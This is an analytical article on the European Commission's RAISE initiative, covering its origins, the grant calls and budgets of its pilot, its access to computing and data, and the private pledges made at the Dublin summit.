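# RAISE, the European Commission's Resource for AI Science in Europe

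## Where RAISE came from and what it is meant to do

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a European Union initiative to pool computing power, data, researchers and money for research on artificial intelligence and its use in other scientific fields. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced it in spring 2025, set out its design that October and launched a pilot on 3 November. The Commission calls RAISE a virtual institute, meaning that it links existing research groups through shared programmes and resources and has no site or laboratories of its own. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, pays for the pilot. A full-scale version depends on the next such programme, proposed for 2028 to 2034.

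The Commission set out RAISE in a "communication", the EU's term for a policy paper that explains what the Commission intends to do. A communication is not a law and does not bind the member states or the European Parliament, so the Commission can only invite their support.

### From a request for advice to the Copenhagen launch

In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, asked the EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism how the Commission could speed up the responsible use of AI in research. Under this mechanism, SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, first reviews the evidence. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, made up of seven senior researchers, then makes recommendations.

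Both reports came out in April 2024. SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) identifies the gap in resources between public and private research as the primary challenge. Until 2014, academic institutions released most of the significant machine-learning systems. Companies have led since then, as the computing these systems need has grown beyond what universities can provide. One of SAPEA's policy options was therefore a publicly funded EU facility for academic AI research that would also be open to scientists from other fields. In an opinion of the same title, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors (2024) set out a design for this facility, which it named the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), alongside a separate funding body, the European AI in Science Council.

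The proposal changed once politicians took it up. In July 2024, while seeking a second term as Commission president, von der Leyen promised in her *Political Guidelines* to set up a "European AI Research Council" that would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", the particle physics laboratory in Switzerland. People soon shortened this to a "CERN for AI", a phrase already in use. CLAIRE (2023), a network of AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, had campaigned for one since 2018. By February 2025, von der Leyen was applying the phrase to the AI Gigafactories, a set of very large computing sites with public and private backing. She called them "akin to a CERN for AI" in the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), which listed the AI Research Council separately. That spring the Commission said the council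 would "take the form of" RAISE, EUbusiness reported.

National ministers, who meet as the Council of the EU, were noncommittal about the idea. Their conclusions of 23 May 2025, *Towards an EU Strategy on Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), only "take note" of it. The ministers asked the Commission to work out the new body's mission and governance with them and to make the best use of existing structures, a request that fits a network better than a new laboratory.

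The European Commission responded with *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), the AI in Science Strategy, adopted on 8 October. Less than four weeks later, Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Ekaterina Zaharieva launched the RAISE pilot at a summit in Copenhagen. The Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) gives the budget as €107 million, €1 million less than the figure in the strategy.

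Science|Business (2025) reported from the summit that the Commission intends to keep the "CERN for AI" promise through RAISE. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said there would be no new physical institute and that the task was "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. Some of her listeners wanted more. Nathan Benaich, an investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, said that after three sessions on RAISE he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure".

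### What the Commission kept of its advisers' design

The advisers described EDIRAS in enough detail to compare it with RAISE point by point. In the table below, the rows from computing to standards cover the five tasks the advisers gave EDIRAS.

| | EDIRAS, as proposed in 2024 | RAISE, as adopted in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Distributed institute, open to new nodes and teams | Virtual institute linking existing groups | Kept |
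| Purpose | Support for researchers using AI in any field, especially where AI is still rare | Use of AI across the sciences, plus research on AI itself | Widened |
| Computing | Massive computing power, with the EU's shared supercomputers as supplier | Access to the same supercomputers and to future AI Gigafactories | Kept, with a new source |
| Cloud | A sustainable cloud infrastructure | No cloud of its own; cooperation with the European Open Science Cloud, a federation of data repositories and services | Dropped as a separate task |
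| Data | A repository of clean, curated datasets | Help in finding gaps and assembling datasets | Changed |
| Talent | Access to interdisciplinary talent; European PhD schools | Research networks, doctoral networks, fellowships | Kept |
| Standards and training | An advisory and skills unit inside the institute | Commission guidelines, and a model-evaluation hub at its Joint Research Centre | Moved outside, in part |
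| Funding | A separate council with flexible money | Calls for proposals under Horizon Europe | Council dropped |
| National money | A framework for matching member state and Commission funds | Aligned national research agendas | Weakened |
| Private sector | Public funding, chiefly for public researchers | Companies as contributors and partners | Changed |
| Governance | A role for research infrastructures' forums in setting it up | Seats for both research communities, member states and companies | Changed |

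The loss of the funding council probably matters most. The advisers meant it to give a scattered institute cohesion and visibility, with money that could respond quickly to developments abroad and reach researchers new to AI. In the strategy, the Commission agrees that funding in this field should be flexible and fast, but it pays for the pilot through Horizon Europe, its ordinary research programme. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning specialist at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, told the Copenhagen summit that Horizon Europe projects then under way had fixed their plans before ChatGPT came out and had little room to change them. Zaharieva has said she wants to let scientists change course mid-project.

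The advisers asked for both an institute and a council. Von der Leyen promised a council, and the Commission then set up an institute, which it presented as the form the council would take.

The Commission also differs from the advisers on whom to help first. They rejected a single flagship objective and wanted special attention for disciplines that use AI little. RAISE instead centres on networks of excellence, which are consortia of leading laboratories that follow a joint research agenda in one field. The Commission expects training, fellowships and exchanges to spread their knowledge to everyone else. This may well produce better science early on, but whether it helps the historians and small universities the advisers had in mind depends on how well those measures work.

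### The Commission's diagnosis

The Commission names three weaknesses in European research: scattered resources and effort, poor access to computing power and data, and worldwide competition for talent.

About 90% of public research funding in the EU comes from national budgets, which partly explains why European research is fragmented. It also limits how far the Commission can reduce that fragmentation, because it can coordinate only what member states are willing to align.

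The Commission, citing Pilz and colleagues (2025), puts the EU's 2025 share of world AI computing capacity at less than 5%, against 75% for the United States and 15% for China. These figures cover only specialised AI chips. European researchers published more papers using AI than anyone else until 2017, when China and the United States began to overtake them. The EU now has 6% of the world's AI players, by the Commission's count, and 3% of AI patents.

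The Commission wants to train and keep AI scientists, as well as research engineers and data stewards, whose career paths differ from a professor's.

The Commission mostly compares Europe with America and China, whereas SAPEA compared public laboratories with companies. The two gaps overlap, but closing one need not close the other. A European company could install new chips and raise the EU's share without giving a university biologist any computing time. The Commission does recognise the biologist's problem. Researchers told it that they struggle to obtain computing power or to use it well, and many come to depend on private providers. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors also found that many scholars, including some top AI experts, barely knew how to get access to the tools and machines Europe already had, which a coordinating body can help with even if it buys no chips.

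### Two aims and the reasons for joining them

The first aim of RAISE is AI in science, which means using AI as a tool in other fields of research. The second is science for AI, which means fundamental research on AI itself, including work on systems that are safer and easier to explain.

The Commission combines AI research with the use of AI in science because it expects each to improve the other. Better AI gives scientists better tools, and building those tools for hard scientific problems produces new AI techniques. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example. Its creators won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and two million researchers use it. It also needed high-quality experimental data, which the European Molecular Biology Laboratory supplied. The Commission cites Google DeepMind and AISSAI, an initiative of the French research organisation CNRS, as already combining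 the two kinds of work. The American NAIRR, by contrast, pools only data and computing power for researchers.

The Commission also cites public trust as a reason for RAISE. It quotes a Eurobarometer survey in which only 38% of Europeans said they trust scientific discoveries made with AI, and it hopes that more transparent and reliable systems will protect the credibility of research that relies on them.

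The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, accepted the pairing but proposed in its *Response to the call for evidence* that funding go first to making AI trustworthy, then shift towards applications as that work succeeds. It also said that general-purpose models increasingly outperform specialised ones, including in translation and medical diagnosis. If this is right, it is a problem for a plan built around disciplines, because a network could spend years on a model for its own field and see a general model from elsewhere overtake it. Europe's fundamental AI research would then matter more than the Commission's emphasis on individual fields suggests, although each field's data and laboratories would remain valuable whichever kind of model performed better.

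### How it would work in materials science

The strategy gives one worked example, a network of excellence for materials science. It would bring together laboratories that use AI to analyse, discover and test materials, some of them in industrial settings, and have them agree on a common research agenda.

The laboratories would first share their data and results in the formats of the Materials Commons, a planned European digital infrastructure for research on advanced materials. Data specialists would help turn those records into datasets for training AI. With computing time on dedicated machines, the network could then train foundation models to simulate and design new materials. Foundation models are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Automated laboratories would make and test the candidate materials in a closed loop, in which the model uses the test results to choose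 the next candidates. The Commission cites an estimate that combining AI and robotics in this way could identify and validate new materials more than 1,000 times faster than conventional methods.

The intended results include batteries, solar cells and carbon-capture materials, with start-ups to bring them to market and fellowships to pass on the skills. The scheme is plausible, and materials science is a favourable case, as one of the fields where AI use is growing fastest, at almost 50% a year. But every later step depends on the first. The Commission lists data silos, incompatible formats and barriers to sharing among the persistent problems of European science, and a company with a promising battery material has obvious reasons to keep its measurements private.

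### One site or many

CERN, which twelve countries founded by international treaty in 1954, is organised very differently from RAISE. It has its own site and staff, is funded entirely with public money, and answers to a governing body on which each member country has one scientific and one political delegate. Because the treaty secures its funding, it can plan over decades. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens attribute CERN's success to these features and find none of them in the Commission's initiatives. Hoos chairs the board of CAIRNE and Irgens is deputy chair, so they are defending their own long campaign, but they are right about how RAISE is set up. It has no treaty and no site, it seeks private contributions, and its pilot money comes from a programme that ends in 2027.

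In making their case for a single centre, they argue that no European country alone could rival the United States or the Soviet Union in science after the Second World War, and that Europe faces a very similar challenge in AI today. They say CERN reached the critical mass needed for the hardest problems by concentrating talent, money and machines in one place. In the Humboldt Foundation's *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, Hoos said that people at CERN exchange ideas as well as run an accelerator, and that a network also needs a hub. The Centre for Future Generations adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their breakthroughs by putting elite researchers close together with enormous computing resources. It also thinks that one protected site would make it easier to guard research that others could misuse.

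In May 2024, three of the chief scientific advisers answered this view in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* (Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni, 2024). They began by arguing that AI will change every discipline, so every university needs fair access to the new resources. They warned that a prestigious central institute could draw the best people away from universities and companies across Europe, and that the EU would then need other policies to repair the damage. They pointed to Britain's Alan Turing Institute, where a review panel had called the centralised governance "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole community. They also reported finding no consensus among scientists on the question.

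The British example is weaker evidence than they took it to be, because the panel criticised who sat on the board, and a network can have an unrepresentative board too. The worry about staff is more serious, though CERN is a partial counterexample, since many of its researchers come for a limited time and take what they have learned home. On the other side, the comparison with CERN is weakest on equipment, because particle physicists have to gather around an accelerator, whereas an AI researcher can use a supercomputer from another country. The remaining argument for one site is that people work in the same building, which is probably more valuable for a team building a frontier model than for a climate scientist who wants to apply one. The distributed form therefore suits AI in science better than it suits science for AI, though the Commission has asked RAISE to serve both.

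The Centre for Future Generations proposed a mixed design, with a central hub whose own researchers would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI, and time-limited projects across Europe whose directors could hire teams and move money quickly. It wanted the whole body to be independent of the Commission so that it could pay competitive salaries, perhaps as a joint undertaking, a legal form the EU already uses for its supercomputers. The Commission adopted only the distributed part. Hoos and Irgens now want a coalition of member states and like-minded countries, rather than the Commission, to found the centre.

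## The pilot's research grants and what they pay for

The RAISE pilot consists of six calls for proposals under Horizon Europe. For each call, the European Commission describes the work it wants and sets a budget, consortia of institutions from several countries apply, and outside experts score the proposals out of 15. The Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) lists five of the calls in the part that cuts across scientific fields and the sixth, for research on AI itself, in the part on digital technology and industry.

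| Call | Budget | Grants | Deadline | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of excellence for materials science | €15 million | 1 | 21 April 2026 | 1 of 5 proposals won |
| Network of excellence for agriculture and environmental pollution | €12.8 million | 1 | 21 April 2026 | 1 of 6 proposals won |
| "Science for AI" network | €17 million | 1 | 15 April 2026 | 1 of 4 proposals won |
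| Doctoral networks | €30 million | No fixed number | 24 November 2026 | Closed, no results yet |
| Automated discovery in materials science | €29 million, later €26.5 million | 3 | 2 February 2027 | Open |
| Automated discovery in food research | €3 million | 1 | 2 February 2027 | Open |

### How the budget adds up

The original budgets total €106.8 million, which rounds to the €107 million the Commission announced at the launch. The €108 million in the AI in Science Strategy is probably an earlier estimate, since the Commission adopted the work programme two months later. The €17 million for "Science for AI" comes from Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*. Ideal-ist is a network of national advisers to Horizon Europe applicants, and its website reproduces the Commission's call pages.

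In a draft amendment of May 2026, the European Commission planned to cut €2.5 million from the call on automated discovery in materials science, and the call opened in October with the smaller budget. This reduced the total of the six budgets to €104.3 million. The Commission has also added a topic to the 2027 call, so the final total may be higher.

This total excludes several sums that people mention alongside RAISE, including €600 million from Horizon Europe for AI Gigafactories, €3 million for a secretariat and €30 million for a call for scientific foundation models. Science|Business (2025) listed that call among RAISE's and expected it in early 2026, but Ideal-ist's *AI Foundation models in science (GenAI4EU) (RIA)* gives its closing date as 23 September 2025, six weeks before the RAISE launch. The call offered five grants of about €6 million each for models in materials science, climate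 change, environmental pollution and agriculture. Winners must normally release their models for other scientists to use. The Commission expects the RAISE networks to cooperate with these projects but doesn't count them as part of the pilot.

The three networks of excellence and the doctoral networks have a combined budget of €75 million. Only the €30 million for the doctoral networks is set aside for training, although the networks of excellence will also supervise some young researchers. Gülen (2025), in *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*, describes the full €75 million as money to train new AI researchers.

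The choice of fields seems to follow the source of the money. According to EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), the five cross-field calls draw mainly on two of Horizon Europe's thematic budgets, one for digital technology and industry and the other for food and the environment. At the launch, the European Commission spoke of better cancer treatments and better predictions of earthquake impact, but the pilot has no network for medicine or earth science. Climate science has no network either, though it has a share of the foundation-model call. Researchers in these fields can still apply for doctoral networks, which are open to every discipline.

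### What a thematic network has to do

The networks for materials science and for agriculture and environmental pollution have almost the same conditions. Each has a single grant for one consortium of leading laboratories, at least half of which must have a record of developing new AI tools for research. The Slovenian government's *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, a set of slides for applicants, advises that materials scientists, not AI specialists, should lead the materials network.

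The consortium first draws up a research agenda for its whole field, naming the large scientific problems that AI could help to solve. It chooses priorities among them and sets targets and milestones, and its members do the research jointly. The consortium must also find, clean and combine datasets, release them with its AI models, and develop common standards and benchmarks so that other groups can compare their results. It must treat the other RAISE networks as "privileged partners", sharing data, results, expertise and infrastructure with them. Summer schools, staff exchanges and jointly supervised fellowships are meant to spread the methods to institutes outside the network.

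The Commission sets no minimum for the data a network must release and lets the consortium set the targets. This is understandable, because the Commission does not know which measurements a battery laboratory can release. But a consortium could set modest targets and meet them without removing the existing barriers to data sharing.

Each network also passes on part of its grant through an open competition for small grants of up to €60,000. Groups in EU countries or countries associated with Horizon Europe can apply. In materials science, a small grant can either help a group learn the network's methods or pay it for data, expertise or models that the network lacks. In agriculture and pollution research, the Commission expects recipients to contribute something of their own as well as learn.

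At least 85% of the money must go to the consortium's own work. That leaves at most €2.25 million for small grants in materials science and €1.92 million for those in agriculture and pollution research, together enough for 69 grants of the maximum size. This is about 4% of the pilot's budget, which is very little for a scheme that relies on leading laboratories to share their knowledge with everyone else.

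The Commission had informed applicants of the results by mid-August 2026, close to its target of the first week of that month. Ideal-ist's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science (RAISE pilot) (RIA)* reproduces the scores. Four of the five materials proposals, requesting €58.0 million in total, passed the quality threshold. The winner scored the maximum 15, and the others all scored below 13. In agriculture and pollution research, experts ruled one of the six proposals ineligible and passed the other five, which requested €62.3 million in total. The winner scored 13. Each call has one proposal in reserve. An independent observer found no significant faults in the procedure.

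The published results do not name either winning consortium, so outsiders cannot yet tell which laboratories or countries will benefit. The small number of bids is also hard to interpret. Each field has only one grant, which gives laboratories good reason to join a single large consortium, so the five proposals in materials science may represent a large part of the field in Europe.

### Research on AI itself

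Only one of the six calls, "Science for AI", funds fundamental AI research, and it accounts for about 16% of the original budget. The Centre for Future Generations had wanted fundamental research to come first. The Commission also plans to bring into RAISE some projects from the European Innovation Council's Pathfinder scheme, which funds early-stage research.

The Commission wants the winning consortium to operate as a distributed "European AI Institute". Its members must be established institutions with their own facilities and a significant number of AI research teams, and each must prove its excellence by objective criteria. They will write a five-year agenda for the next frontier in AI, run a common research programme, and jointly supervise doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. In the first year they must also invite other leading laboratories and individual experts to come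 forward as collaborators.

Some of the conditions are more typical of industrial research. The Commission expects the work to advance from a technological concept to something that works in a laboratory. That is an awkward measure for fundamental research, where the result may be a theorem or an explanation. A member that wants to sell its results or license them exclusively must notify the authorities, who can object for up to four years after the project ends.

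Ideal-ist records four proposals. Experts excluded one as inadmissible and another as ineligible, which left two, with combined funding requests of €34.0 million. The winner, whose name is not in the results, scored 12.5, which is well above the pass mark but the lowest winning score of the three networks. Only two of the call's eleven other topics had a winning score as low, and each of those had a single applicant. The Commission had only two teams to choose from for what it hopes will become Europe's distributed AI institute, probably partly because of a requirement that favours large, well-established institutions.

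### Doctoral networks from the reserve list

RAISE has €30 million for doctoral networks, which are groups of organisations that recruit and train doctoral candidates together. It selects the networks through the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's established scheme for training researchers and moving them between countries, rather than running its own competition. *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science (RAISE pilot)*, on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the procedure.

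A consortium applying to the ordinary 2026 competition for doctoral networks can declare an interest in RAISE, and must then explain how its proposal fits. Experts score every proposal by the usual criteria. The best win ordinary grants, and the next-best go on a reserve list. The Commission shortlists the highest-scoring proposals on that list that asked to join RAISE, until their combined requests reach about €90 million, three times the available money. Experts then judge how relevant each shortlisted proposal is to AI in science, and the final ranking for RAISE grants depends on both this judgement and the original score.

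The arrangement saves applicants from writing a second proposal and the Commission from evaluating it. It also means RAISE funds the runners-up, since the strongest proposals on AI in science will already have won ordinary grants. The runners-up may well be good projects, but the €30 million mostly pays for more places in an existing scheme.

To qualify, every doctoral candidate must develop new AI methods for a scientific field, or contribute significantly to developing them, and must produce results in that field. The Commission excludes projects that would lead only to computer science papers or that simply use existing AI systems as instruments. A historian could qualify by building a model to date manuscripts, but not by giving the manuscripts to a commercial chatbot. The rule protects the scheme from applicants who add AI to an ordinary project to get the money. But if general-purpose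 models become the best tools in many fields, as the Centre for Future Generations expects, the rule could exclude some of the most useful research, which would consist of applying those models well.

The scheme pays up to about €8,420 a month for each candidate, according to Digital AI Finance's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science*, an unofficial guide for applicants. This includes €4,250 for living costs, €2,800 for the host institutions, and the rest for mobility and family allowances. At that rate, €30 million would support about 100 candidates for three years. A €60,000 grant from one of the thematic networks would cover one candidate for about seven months.

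### Laboratories that plan their own experiments

The remaining calls are for automated scientific discovery. The Commission wants to equip laboratories that already have advanced automation with AI software that can plan an experiment, run it on the instruments, analyse the result and choose the next one. People must still oversee the process. Most of the money is for software, though applicants can buy equipment if they justify it. According to an information-day note in Ideal-ist's *Automated Scientific Discovery*, a laboratory could also spend a small part of its grant on completing its automation.

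Materials science has three grants of about €9 million each. The original call left room for other disciplines, but the Commission has since narrowed it to materials science, with drug discovery among the possible uses. The €3 million grant for food research is for work on fermentation, which could yield alternative proteins and fats, according to Ideal-ist.

These projects are closer to a product than anything else in the pilot, and they cover a part of the materials example that the network of excellence cannot easily fund. But they favour laboratories that are already well equipped. The Commission encourages international collaboration, but it bars organisations established in China from all five cross-field calls.

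### Whether the money is enough

At the Copenhagen summit, the investor Nathan Benaich called EU investments in AI "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Jan Palmowski, secretary general of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities, told the summit that he supported RAISE and accepted that this was a pilot, but that the full version would need "much more ambitious funding". The Commission says it will expand RAISE in the next framework programme, from 2028. It also aims to double Horizon Europe's yearly investment in AI to more than €3 billion, as Gülen reported.

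The target implies that Horizon Europe now invests about €1.5 billion a year in AI. RAISE's grants, spread over the 2026 and 2027 budgets, come to a little over €50 million a year, or about 3.5% of that. Most of any increase could therefore go to work unrelated to RAISE. Horizon Europe's overall budget is already fixed until 2027, so extra money for AI will largely have to come from other research.

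Benaich was speaking of EU investment in AI as a whole, and his figures are far beyond what a research programme could provide. Ten times the present sum would be €15 billion a year, more than Horizon Europe spends on all of science in an average year. Palmowski's demand is easier to meet and defend. If a network had fifteen members, a €15 million grant would give each at most €1 million for the whole project. A laboratory could hire a few researchers with that, but would have to get the computing power for a large model elsewhere.

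Russo, the Commission director, said in Copenhagen that the aim was to outpace the United States and China, which in her view lacked "a strategy and dedicated actions on AI science". Her description of the United States was out of date almost at once, because that same autumn the US Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. AZoM's *SLAC’S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes how the department's SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory was ready to contribute its research facilities and very large datasets from the beginning. Unlike the department, the Commission has no comparable laboratories of its own to call on for RAISE, and has to assemble each network through a competition.

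### From call to grant

Thomas Riisgaard Hansen, managing director of Digital Research Centre Denmark, said that speed was missing in Copenhagen and that he would have liked an "Apple keynote", with the money available the next day. Science|Business warned that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. The Commission had already agreed in its strategy that speed matters.

The two thematic Horizon Europe calls opened on 6 January 2026 and closed on 21 April. Applicants had their results less than four months later, within the five months that the rules allow. Ideal-ist estimates that the consortia will sign their grant agreements by 21 December, and the "Science for AI" consortium by 15 December. If so, the first networks could start work in early 2027, at least a year sooner than Science|Business had warned.

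The later calls will take longer. The Commission moved the opening of the automated discovery call from 22 September to 13 October 2026 but kept the deadline, so applicants have three weeks less to apply. Winners should hear by July 2027 and sign their grant agreements by October. Under the same time limits, the doctoral networks would sign in about July 2027 and then still have to recruit, so some candidates may not start until 2028.

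Riisgaard Hansen's complaint therefore holds, even though the forecast was too pessimistic. By Ideal-ist's dates, the first signatures will come more than thirteen months after the launch. The winners wrote their plans before the end of April 2026, so their ideas about AI will be at least eight months old when the work begins.

### Room to change course

This delay would do less harm if researchers could easily revise their plans, a freedom that Kreshuk missed in Horizon Europe and that Zaharieva wants to introduce. The calls provide a little of this freedom. The networks write their research agendas after they have won the money, so they can take account of what has happened in the meantime. The thematic networks can use small grants to bring in a group with a new method, and the "Science for AI" consortium has to look for more collaborators in its first year. But the Commission applies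 its standard legal and financial rules to the thematic networks, and the only exception it lists is permission to award small grants. A consortium that wanted to replace its main approach with a better one would have to negotiate the change with the Commission, much as the projects Kreshuk described would have had to.

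## Computing power, data and private pledges

The grants in RAISE's €107 million pilot go mostly to people and software. A network training a large model also needs usable data and time on AI chips. The Commission has promised to help with both, and has asked companies and foundations to contribute. Researchers can use only some of these resources so far.

| Resource | Intended users | State in early December 2026 |
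|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers and AI Factories | Researchers and companies, with priority for selected EU-funded projects | In use |
| Reserved time at AI Gigafactories | Scientists and start-ups | Not available |
| European Open Science Cloud | Researchers in every field | Some services running, federation still growing |
| Data Labs | Scientists who work with AI | Announced, with design work planned for 2026 |
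| Datasets from the RAISE networks | Researchers in each network's field | None, as the grants are not yet signed |
| Private pledges | Researchers across Europe | Seven contributors since October |

### Supercomputer time

EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, buys and runs the EU's shared supercomputers. An AI Factory is a centre that offers AI services around one of these machines. Its staff help users develop algorithms, adapt their software to a supercomputer and test large models. Many centres specialise in particular scientific fields. This support should help researchers who can get computing power but struggle to use it well.

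In its October 2025 strategy, the European Commission expected EuroHPC's AI computing capacity to more than triple thanks to machines being added or upgraded in 2025 and 2026. Even if all AI computing capacity in the EU tripled while the rest of the world's stayed the same, the EU's share would rise only from 5% to about 14%, and EuroHPC owns only part of that. The Commission quotes a 2024 Stanford brief's conclusion that no university in the world could build a frontier AI system to match industry's. The new machines are unlikely to change that, though they should be enough for many models built for a single field.

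EuroHPC has also introduced an access mode called "AI for Science and for Collaborative EU Projects", which lets selected EU-funded projects skip a second review and go ahead of other requests for computing time. Outside experts already reviewed these projects' science when the teams applied for EU grants. If the teams had to apply separately for computing time, a second panel could reject them even though their research was already funded. The Commission says RAISE will work with EuroHPC to guarantee such projects a place on the capacity reserved for them.

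Priority access to computing power is probably the most useful thing RAISE offers today, but it means a longer wait for other users unless capacity grows faster than demand. At the Copenhagen launch, Commission director Maria Cristina Russo said RAISE would give large-scale AI to a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. However, researchers get priority only as part of a selected EU-funded project. Most public research money comes from national budgets, so many good projects will not qualify.

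The second review may also have had some value. Experts who score grant proposals look mainly at the research plan and may not notice that a team's software would waste most of a supercomputer's capacity. The AI Factories' staff could catch such problems if teams consult them before their allotted computing time begins.

### The €600 million for AI Gigafactories

AI Gigafactories would do what AI Factories do on a much larger scale, with money from the EU, member states, regions and private investors. The Commission plans to spend up to €600 million from Horizon Europe on reserved time at these sites. This is the largest sum connected with RAISE, more than five times the pilot's grants and close to the roughly €700 million that Horizon Europe spent on AI in science in 2025. The Commission's strategy lists it as part of the RAISE pilot, but the €107 million does not include it.

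The €600 million would buy time on the machines but no stake in them. If an hour on one AI chip cost €3, the money would pay for 200 million hours, or about 23,000 chips running nonstop for a year. Scientists would share this time with start-ups, and the Commission's strategy does not specify how much each group would get.

Researchers would get access to machines that no university could afford, without paying to build them, and the sites' private investors could count on a public customer. But the same money would cover forty more networks of excellence the size of the one for materials science. Those networks would be poor value if they had nowhere to train their models, but so would a great deal of computing time with few funded teams to use it. The Commission has so far planned far more money for the computing than for the teams.

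The strategy could not release the €600 million by itself, because the Commission has to commit the money under the rules of Horizon Europe, which ends in 2027. The Commission had meant to secure the access by the end of 2025, but in November 2026 the dispute over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 was holding up the plan for seven gigafactory sites.

The delay could hurt researchers more than the gigafactories. Governments can still agree on the sites late and pay for them from the next budget, but the Commission has to use Horizon Europe's money before the programme closes. If there are no firm contracts by then, it may have to choose between paying in advance for computing that does not exist and spending the money on something else. The RAISE networks would be wise to plan around EuroHPC's machines for their first years.

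### Finding and preparing data

CERN has stored about one exabyte, or a million terabytes, of data from experiments at its Large Hadron Collider. Few fields outside particle physics have a single institution that collects so much. In biotechnology, the European Commission notes, researchers have to combine many types of data from different organisms, regions and experimental set-ups before AI can make full use of them. The Commission regards Europe as a world leader in carefully curated scientific data, but finds that researchers do not get full value from the open databases they have.

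The Commission's main remedy is a set of Data Labs inside the AI Factories. A team that wants to predict how farm chemicals reach rivers, for example, might need soil measurements from one repository, water tests from another and weather records from a third, all in different formats. A Data Lab would link the three sources, and could clean the records, convert them to a common format and advise on data protection law. The team could then train its model on the supercomputer at the same AI Factory. It could do all this without a Data Lab, but the next team with a similar question would probably have to repeat the work.

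Much of the data would come from the European Open Science Cloud, the EU's federation of research repositories. The Data Labs would also connect to the EU's other "data spaces", shared systems for exchanging data in a particular sector. The health data space has had its own EU law since 2025. The Commission planned to support the design of the Data Labs during 2026, including their link to the Open Science Cloud. Since October 2026 researchers have also had the RAISE Hub, a website. EGI, a federation of computing centres that serve research, describes it in *RAISE Hub* (2026) as a single place to find data, computing power and expertise. Such a directory saves time, but a researcher who finds a dataset there may still need months to prepare it for training a model.

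Some data is not in any repository. Chemists, for example, seldom publish failed recipes, so a model that uses only published results is trained on few failures. The Commission has asked the RAISE networks to find and fill such gaps, because their members know their own fields best. It scheduled this task for the end of 2025, but the networks had not signed their grant agreements by early December 2026. Researchers in fields outside the networks will have to look for their own gaps. Filling a gap can require new experiments, which cost far more than cleaning up old records.

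Scientific papers are also data, but the obstacle to using them is often legal. The Commission promised to collect evidence on whether researchers need better access to publicly funded results and more freedom to reuse publications. Large publishers have a direct interest in the outcome, and two publishers are among the first contributors to RAISE.

### The pledges made in Dublin

The Commission opened its pledging scheme on 15 October 2026, at the European AI in Science Summit in Dublin. Companies and philanthropic organisations can offer researchers AI models, computing capacity, cloud services, software licences or data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). They can also pay for fellowships and training, or give money. The Commission wants these contributions to add to public funding, not replace it.

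Seven organisations made the first commitments:

- The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk
- Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the world's AI chips
- Elsevier, a publisher of scientific journals
- Sanofi, a French drug company
- Frontiers, a Swiss publisher of open-access journals
- Mistral, a French developer of AI models
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory

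The Brussels Times gives no amounts for the pledges. Elsevier announced its pledge the same day in a press release, *Elsevier Commits to Accelerate AI-Driven Science Across Europe* (2026).

Each contributor has to show sustained support for AI in science beyond its direct commercial interests. The Commission will find this condition hard to apply, because a gift that is useful to scientists can also serve the contributor's commercial interests. A company that gives scientists free use of its model also gains users who may pay later and recommend the product to their students. Elsevier and Frontiers sell services to the same institutions they have offered to help.

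The Commission will review the scheme every year, and the pledges and progress on them will be presented at future summits. This gives contributors some reason to keep their word, because few companies want to explain a broken promise to scientists and ministers. It works best when a pledge has an amount and a date, because it would be very hard to show that a contributor had broken a vague promise, such as one to "support training".

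The United States had attracted far larger offers a week earlier. According to *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were donating $2.4 billion in AI credits to the Genesis Mission, roughly twenty times the budget of RAISE's grant calls. This comparison somewhat overstates the American programme's advantage, because credits are worth their full price only to someone who would otherwise have paid it, and they usually cost the donor less to provide. Nvidia and Google contributed to both programmes, but only the American one came with a headline figure.

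### A foundation model for physics

The most concrete project to come out of the Dublin summit is between CERN and Mistral, which signed a statement of intent to develop foundation models for science, starting with a "Large Physics Model".

When protons collide in the Large Hadron Collider, the detectors record electrical signals, and physicists have to work out which particles produced them. They now use a chain of specialised algorithms, each passing its results to the next. CERN and Mistral want to train a single model to learn the whole chain from billions of simulated collisions. Physicists already know which particles were present in the simulations, so they can check the model's answers. The finished model should also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors.

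The need is real because an upgrade to the collider, due to start operating around 2030, will increase the number of collisions tenfold. Physics is also a good place to try the idea because it has huge amounts of consistent data and precise ways to test a result. Moving from simulation to real collisions is risky, since a model can learn the quirks of the simulation along with the physics. This matters most for unexpected signals, which a simulation of known physics leaves out.

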